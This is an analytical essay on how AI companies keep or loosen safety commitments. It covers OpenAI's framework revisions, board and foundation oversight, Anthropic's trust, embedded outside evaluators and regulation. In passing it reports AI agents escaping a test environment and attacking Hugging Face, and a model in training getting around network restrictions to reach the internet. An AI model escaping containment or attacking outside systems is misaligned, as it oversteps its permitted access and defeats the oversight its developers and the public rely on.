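The 2023 version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this list with biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs strong safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during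 development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for safeguards. The new version does explain more clearly what evidence OpenAI needs before it can call a safeguard sufficient. It also lists the changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders can apply the four questions about erosion and correction to individual clauses.

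The clearest case is persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop assessing this risk before release. OpenAI explained that the framework now covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It still bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates misuse, but these measures are weaker than the old rule because they mostly work after people have the model.

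OpenAI's 2023 framework had not yet blocked a model's release over persuasion, but it was getting closer to doing so. OpenAI had rated several earlier models "medium" for persuasion, one level below the rating that would have blocked release. Nobody outside the company had to approve removing persuasion from the framework. The removal was therefore erosion, although OpenAI was open about it and gave a reason that people can dispute.

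The new version also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90 per cent of misuse attempts and a rival's stop 40 per cent. Misusers would probably go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that dropping to 50 per cent would make little difference. If another company then released a similar model that stopped only 20 per cent, OpenAI could make the same argument again. The least careful developer would then set the standard for every company with such a clause. Anthropic's policy had a similar provision at the time.

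Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework updated but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Obsolete. OpenAI had earlier promised to test versions of its models with extra training in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering. Such tests help show what a determined attacker could get out of a model. In the 2025 text, OpenAI suggests this extra training mainly for models whose weights it plans to release. One argument for the narrower rule is that attackers can do less with a model without its weights, but weights can be stolen.

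### Releases without safety reports

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Obsolete points out that the company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such reports for its frontier models. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. But it had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, which called it a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly the most capable model on the market, in March without a safety report. The company called the release "experimental" and published a report later in April.

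Both companies left their promises unchanged but disputed whether those promises applied to a particular release. That looks like circumvention, although GPT-4.1 may not have needed a safety report. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is at least plausible, since the company already had stronger reasoning models. Google's argument that its model was "experimental" is harder to defend, because the word described the stage of the release rather than the model's capabilities.

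The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI cut the time for safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous". OpenAI has published no record of testing times that would confirm or refute the report.

### Who was responsible for catastrophic risks

The people in charge of OpenAI's safety work have changed much more often than its chief executive. The Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, began work in 2023 under Aleksander Mądry. The company reassigned him in July 2024 and replaced him with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who gave up the role in spring 2025 to work on healthcare. OpenAI then told Obsolete that several teams shared the work and that a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, oversaw it. The committee's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI hoped would combine continuity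 with fresh perspectives. Nuclear regulators have also tried to combine the two, but they let an inspector stay at a plant for years.

Frequent changes make it harder to remember how the company used to apply a rule. A former employee told Obsolete that because safety work was so divided, "I could never really tell what we had promised". This fits the earlier argument about staff departures.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the report and argued that no single team could now see all the risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all reported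 to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin added the denial and admitted she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams were responsible for separate risks, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call them a team. The framework requires assessments but does not require a single team to do them. The reported change would be erosion only if the assessments got worse, and neither account gives evidence on whether they did. It is also unclear how much of the change was new, since OpenAI had described a similar division of the work more than a year earlier.

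### The letter from three dismissed researchers

Tomek Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI when METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni about a week before 8 October 2026. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI, that conduct the company had considered normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for dismissal.

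The letter gives a separate defence for each of them:

- Korbak followed OpenAI's policies on outside contacts as they stood, while the company was still writing new ones during the investigation.
- Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI models easy to monitor. Senior staff and board members knew about this, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for the access to end. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

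They also denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

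OpenAI replied the next day, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, but gave no details of the breach. It usually keeps such matters private, which protects former employees but also prevents outsiders from checking its account.

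The researchers recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports Wang's remark that OpenAI's leaders claimed to agree strongly with the letter. The company signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November, so it did not retreat from its promise on outside assessors as the researchers had feared. But its reply to the letter offered no clear rules for employees, so someone at OpenAI who noticed a broken promise in late 2026 could not be sure how much they were allowed to tell METR.

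### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks over safety in 2026, under the same chief executive. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, linked this finding and the Hugging Face attack to the need for stronger safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development over safety, and noted that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pause once a model became Critical.

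This is the best example in either company's history of a written commitment followed by the costly action it required, but it is hard to say whether OpenAI kept the commitment in full. The framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified Critical-level safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes smaller-scale work continuing under stricter controls, and a large training run restarting on 28 August after new security requirements were in place.

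The 2025 framework also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was still rewriting it in mid-August. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, to a small group of vetted customers.

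The second pause was broader. On 20 September, a model in training got around network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

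NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman said in an essay on 30 November that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". They gave no figure. The pause lasted eleven days, which is short compared with the years OpenAI has spent developing these models, but a shelved release can cost much more because customers may move to a rival.

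Altman had also announced a safeguard that applies earlier in development. He said in September that the older frameworks had focused on releasing finished models, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. This looks like a correction, since it adds a test that the old rule lacked. Altman also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

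People who trust long-serving leaders can fairly cite these decisions as evidence, but self-interest could also explain them. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR had just published its findings about the Hugging Face attack, and another escape might have brought lawsuits or regulation. In terms of the earlier model, both the chance of punishment and the size of the loss had risen sharply. Fortune reported that OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but admitted that the attack had made them more urgent.

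OpenAI's leaders don't think restraint by one company is enough. According to Free Press Journal, the November essay proposed shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind, and said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Like the 2018 promise to stop competing, that commitment leaves OpenAI to decide when its condition is met.

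### DeepMind's ethics board and its bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee how the company used the technology. Google never publicly named the members. In 2017 DeepMind started a research unit on ethics and society, which studied the effects of AI but had no power over Google.

DeepMind's founders also sought more independence from Google, its owner. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, like one a non-profit might use. They argued that a single company should not control powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it depended on Google to fund its research.

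This history doesn't fit the claim about long-serving leaders well. Hassabis had been in charge for more than ten years when he asked for a stronger outside check on his own laboratory's technology, and Google refused. Larry Page ran Google when it promised the ethics board, but Pichai was in charge when it ended the talks. Stewardship theory would predict that a successor feels less bound by someone else's promise. But Google had done little to make the ethics board visible even under Page, so the change of leader can't explain everything.

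If the founders had won independence, the new governing body would have counted as an external check under the four tests only if people other than the founders had chosen its members. Independence could also have freed the laboratory from its owner's objections.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google gave up potential business within months of making its 2018 pledge. Thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract, and in June Pichai published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

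In February 2025 Google removed both promises. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

The answers to the four questions suggest erosion. Google's published reason was a general argument about geopolitics that did not identify a fault in the old rule. Google replaced the ban with promises of human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. These might stop some of the same projects, but Google would decide case by case, so protection was weaker. The rule had constrained Google since the year it was adopted, so Google did not drop it at the first test. Google's own leaders approved the removal at a time when competitors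 were taking on more military work.

Hassabis's part in the change is the strongest evidence at either company for the argument about long tenure. TIME reported in 2024 that when DeepMind's leaders sold the company, they obtained a promise that its technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. Eleven years after the sale, Hassabis, who still led DeepMind, helped justify dropping Google's ban.

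But companies with other leaders moved in the same direction before Google did. OpenAI, which Altman had led for less than five years, removed a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg had led for 20 years, opened its models to American defence agencies that November.

### Scores for promises and for paperwork

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that made eight promises to the American government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders try to break its models and whether it reports the models' limitations. For each indicator, a company scored 1 if its own public documents showed that it did what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

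The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the data ended in December 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

A company that scored zero may have had good security and kept the details secret, which would be sensible. A company can also score high despite breaking a promise, because Wang and colleagues tried to be fair by using only what companies had published and excluding press reports and leaks. Leike's 2024 complaints about computing power therefore could not lower OpenAI's score. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises include a way for the public to verify them.

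*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed what companies had promised in writing. It scored 12 frontier safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

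These scores are low partly because the industry is young and the standard is demanding. But a framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could do much better by copying each other. The companies scored particularly low on independent oversight, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had weakened without a clear justification, including at xAI and Google DeepMind. They warn that when a company doesn't list and explain its changes, outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening. Without published reasons, outsiders have to compare the old and new texts to judge whether the company replaced what it removed. Stelling and colleagues also caution that the documents may not reflect what companies do. A written commitment can weaken while the company's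 practice stays the same or improves.

Three hypothetical companies illustrate how much the scores can differ from actual protection. Each told the public that outsiders would test its models for four weeks before release.

| Company | What it does | Score for public disclosure | Score for its written framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Has outsiders test for four weeks, but publishes nothing and has a vague framework | Low | Low |
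| Open | Has outsiders test for one week, publishes an account of it and has a vague framework | High | Low |
| Precise | Has an exact four-week rule in its framework, but skips the tests | Low | High |

Silent protects the public best and has the lowest scores overall. Neither study can therefore show directly whether long-serving leaders keep their promises. Each also gives only one score per company, so neither can show erosion over time. Within these limits, the White House study's results show no obvious pattern by tenure. The six highest-scoring companies all scored at least 60 per cent, and at the end of 2024 their chief executives had served between about three and twenty years.

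### Long tenure or a shared race

Several AI companies loosened their commitments in 2025, although their leaders had been in charge for very different lengths of time.

| Company | Leader and approximate time in charge in 2025 | What the company loosened that year |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Pichai, nine years | Removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance |
| OpenAI | Altman, six years | Stopped testing for persuasion and allowed itself to respond to careless rivals |
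| Anthropic | Amodei, four years | Narrowed a security standard and dropped a promise to define tests in advance |
| xAI | Musk, two years | Weakened parts of its framework without a clear explanation |

This is close to what the competition view predicts, because companies facing the same rivals loosened their safety commitments at about the same time, regardless of who led them. DeepMind included this idea in its framework in February 2025, when it said that its safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If long tenure were the main cause, xAI should have been slower to loosen its commitments than Google.

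These companies had more in common than rivalry. The US government that took office in January 2025 immediately withdrew the previous president's order on AI safety, and models were getting closer to the thresholds in the frameworks. None of the four companies had an outside body that could have blocked the changes, so comparing them cannot show whether such a body would have made a difference.

Neither tenure nor competition explains what happened in 2026 very well. Altman had been in charge for longer by then and the race had not slowed, but OpenAI stopped training twice and shelved a model. Anthropic, also under its original leaders, withdrew its general duty to pause in February but held back new models in November. The difference was that AI agents had attacked a real company and outside investigators had publicly described how it happened.

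Organisations are often careful after an accident, as NASA was after it lost Columbia. A pause at OpenAI with no recent accident and no investigators publishing findings would be much better evidence that its leaders' own commitment caused it.

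## Who can overrule the leaders of AI companies

By December 2026, a charitable foundation had power over OpenAI's releases, a trust could elect most of Anthropic's board, both companies had agreed to give outside researchers access, and several governments had laws on advanced AI. The four tests for an external check help show how effective each of these is: the leaders do not appoint it, it has access to the facts, it can act on them, and the leaders cannot abolish it.

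### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo came from outside it. As directors of a non-profit they had no duty to make money for investors, and any four of them could dismiss the chief executive. They did so, and gave way within days:

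1. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. Brockman resigned.
2. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to change its mind. It hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive instead.
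3. On Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go, and Sutskever signed it too.
4. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes the reversal to the staff revolt and pressure from investors. Both groups had a lot to lose. OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and Microsoft had committed around $13 billion to it. Staff could also leave without risking unemployment, because Microsoft had offered them jobs. The directors' legal powers had not changed, but if they had held out, the company might have lost almost all its staff.

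Another board might have handled Altman's dismissal better. OpenAI's board gave staff no evidence to weigh against their loyalty to him, and it told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. An independent review later found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The episode is good evidence that a popular chief executive is hard to remove. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if directors tried to stop one dangerous product and could explain why, since staff and investors lose much less from a late release than from their leader's removal.

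Toner says the board did not get the information it needed, so by her account it also failed the test of whether it could see the facts. Altman had no formal power to abolish the board, but most of his opponents lost their seats as a result of his return.

### A committee that can halt a release

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors.

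OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring, and the attorneys general used this leverage to obtain concessions. In a memorandum with California, OpenAI confirmed that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. The committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is much easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive.

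But OpenAI can release a model without the committee's approval. Normally, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the committee intervenes. By contrast, medical device manufacturers in the United States have to wait for the regulator's permission, so a slow or distracted regulator delays the sale. To stop a release, the committee needs to learn of a problem early, and most of what it knows about OpenAI's models comes from OpenAI.

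The foundation is also not fully independent of the commercial company, since many of its directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Even a director with no shares has some reason to protect the company's value, because the foundation's wealth depends on it. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the foundation would have $26 billion less for its charitable work.

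OpenAI has tried to keep some of the people overseeing safety apart from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board and the committee in September 2026, and attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano can therefore hear the company's directors discuss a risk and then vote on it in the foundation.

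Christiano joined the committee with doubts about the industry, writing that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the following year and 15 per cent over three years, but warned that these figures expressed his beliefs rather than a precise model. He also said that his fellow committee members took the issue seriously. His appointment makes the committee better able to understand a technical warning, but he is one member, and OpenAI's existing directors chose him.

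Outsiders can't tell how the committee would behave in a real dispute. OpenAI showed that it can hold back a model when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but this doesn't show that the committee would have overruled Altman if he had wanted to release it. As Aprill pointed out, companies like OpenAI don't have to publish much about how they are governed.

The memorandum does make the committee's power harder to remove, because OpenAI would break a written agreement with California by removing it. California has since shown that it is willing to take the company to court.

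### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Ownership and control of the company are largely separate. The table shows who holds each class of share and what it allows them to do, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express.

| Holder | Class of share | Say over the board | Other votes |
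|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | Generally none |
| The seven co-founders, through a company they own | F | 50.1% of the vote for the other three directors | 50.1% on general matters |
| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | A | A share of the remaining 49.9% | A share of the remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Limited | Limited |
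| Strategic business partners | N | Generally none | Generally none |

The co-founders have more votes than the table suggests, because they also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, including some options, and each share carries one vote. But the founders decide together how to vote the group's special share, so four of them could outvote Dario Amodei. By contrast, SpaceX's stock-market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

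The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It cannot directly dismiss Amodei or stop a release. If the trustees thought he was about to release a dangerous model, they would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, or replace them. The four could then outvote the board's other three members and overrule or dismiss him.

That route could be slow, and the trustees might not hear about the model in time. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who studies AI, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to refer such decisions to the board. Anthropic's safety policy does bring the trust in earlier when a Risk Report relies heavily on rivals' conduct, because the trust must approve any such report.

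The trust is only partly independent of the people it oversees, since the founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose two members are Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

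### Changing or ending the trust

When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic wanted this failsafe in case the trust worked badly, but shareholders could also use it to remove a trust that worked well and cost them money. According to Stokel-Walker, the structure is still difficult to alter after the listing, and changes need substantial agreement from several parties.

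The founders' power in such a vote depends on which shares count and how large the majority has to be. Suppose ending the trust took two-thirds of the general shareholder vote. The founders' special share would supply 50.1 of the 66.7 percentage points needed, so they would need only a third of the other votes, and their own ordinary shares would count toward that third. Nobody could end the trust without them. The trust would be much safer if the rule excluded the special share or required the trustees to agree.

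Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the trust's shares disappear or pass to someone with no commitment to its mission. KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance its interests. A person harmed by one of Anthropic's models could sue for the harm, but could not sue the company for neglecting its mission.

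The founders' special vote lapses once most of them have gone. The board will then split into three groups of similar size, each elected for three years. With seven directors, only two or three seats would come up in any year, so anyone seeking a majority would need at least two elections. Many companies once used this structure to discourage hostile takeovers, but it also protects directors who perform badly. While the trust exists, ordinary shareholders would elect only the three directors that the trust does not.

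This works as an expiry clause that takes effect when enough founders leave. Supporters of time limits on founder control want shareholders to reconsider that control after a set number of years, but Anthropic's rule leaves founders in control for as long as enough of them choose to stay.

### Why Anthropic wants it, and why critics doubt it

Anthropic wants to insulate its leaders from market pressure so that they can give up profit when the mission requires it. In the filing, as quoted by The Straits Times, the company warns investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which somewhat weakens their personal interest in growth.

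Well before the listing, Harvard corporate-law scholar Roberto Tallarita argued that unusual boards and ownership rules like these are unlikely to restrain the profit motive. He wrote *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) soon after Altman's return to OpenAI. AI companies need enormous amounts of capital and sought-after staff, so investors and employees can pressure a board even when it has no legal duty to please them.

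His criticism, applied to Anthropic, is that trustees with no money at stake oversee a company in which almost everyone else has a great deal. If they tried to block a very profitable model, staff and investors could side with management, as they did at OpenAI. Warning investors in advance may not prevent this. OpenAI had told its investors before 2023 that its mission took precedence over profit, and they still pressed for Altman's return. But many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its reputation for caution and might support the trustees. Nobody will know how staff and investors would respond until the trustees and the founders disagree about a decision that involves a lot of money.

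Founder control can also shut out people asking for more safety. The Straits Times points to Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Shareholder activists raised child safety policies at its annual meetings for years, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle related claims. Anthropic's founders may be wiser than Meta's management was, but ordinary shareholders who doubted this could not outvote them.

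### What Altman promised and what assessors got

In September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. An ordinary employee can ask a colleague on another team what went wrong last week, or read an internal discussion they hadn't known existed. The four agreements OpenAI signed in November allow much less than that.

Apollo Research is looking for signs that models work against their developers. It can suggest OpenAI staff to talk to, but can talk only to those the company has authorised, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety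 group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

This rule could discourage the most important conversations. In the earlier example, three employees knew about a broken promise and each had a one-in-five chance of reporting it, so there was a 49 per cent chance that at least one would. If having to go through the company cut each person's chance to one in twenty, the chance that anyone would report it would fall to about 14 per cent. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn, partly over their dealings with outsiders, may have made staff even more cautious.

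The other three agreements are narrow in different ways:

- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. METR had also asked to study internal incidents, according to Mowshowitz, and a second, broader assessment depends on further agreement.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish some of what it learns.
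- Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. It has six weeks from early December, and OpenAI had to approve the individuals it sent.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot in unusual detail and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. This is a serious gap, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still experimental. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, can ask for more access, and will publish which requests the company refused.

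Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and can raise disputes with the committee directly. The committee can halt a release but relies heavily on management for its information. It would be a considerably stronger check if the other assessors, who can also see inside the company but can't stop anything themselves, had the same right to report to it.

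OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can seek formal statements about what they have learned informally. The company's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, described access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible. These are real concessions, because outside evaluators used to see little more than a finished model.

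The dispute continued after the programme began. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026). Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to describe the limits on its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that right essential to the pilot. That right at least prevents a company from presenting a partial inspection as a full one.

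### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic went further, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Six people have company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

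| | OpenAI's assessors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Agreed questions about particular models or tests | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Speaking to staff | Approved people; Apollo must involve OpenAI if others approach it | Employees may share freely, outside the excluded categories |
| Excluded | Slack, and material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or property reasons | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture |
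| Publication | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
| Discussing the limits publicly | Apollo and Transluce can | METR can |

METR's right to publish on company practices makes it better placed than OpenAI's assessors to notice a broken promise. If Anthropic said it had tested a model for four weeks, METR could ask the people who ran the tests. In November METR published awkward findings about how far Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research, and NPR notes that the report led to calls for new regulation.

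Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its supervisor or send the examiners away, and the supervisor can order the bank to change. Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, and METR cannot order it to change. In the same announcement, Anthropic says an evaluator needs independence, which includes having no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations, but this does not address who chooses the evaluator.

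Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, the only organisation in the highest tier of Anthropic's three-tier programme. SecureBio, a biosecurity group in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The Indian audit experiment suggests that letting a company choose its inspectors can matter even when the inspectors are capable, though METR's willingness to publish unwelcome results is a good sign.

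### What governments can see and stop

The European Union has the broadest powers on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, carry out its own evaluation of a model, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission has much less influence over a model that a company trains in California and uses only in its own offices.

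California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not give anyone the power to approve or block a model. For a company valued at more than $1 trillion, a month's delay could easily cost more than the fine.

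Older laws, such as those against public nuisance and unfair business practices, may prove more powerful. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under those laws on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

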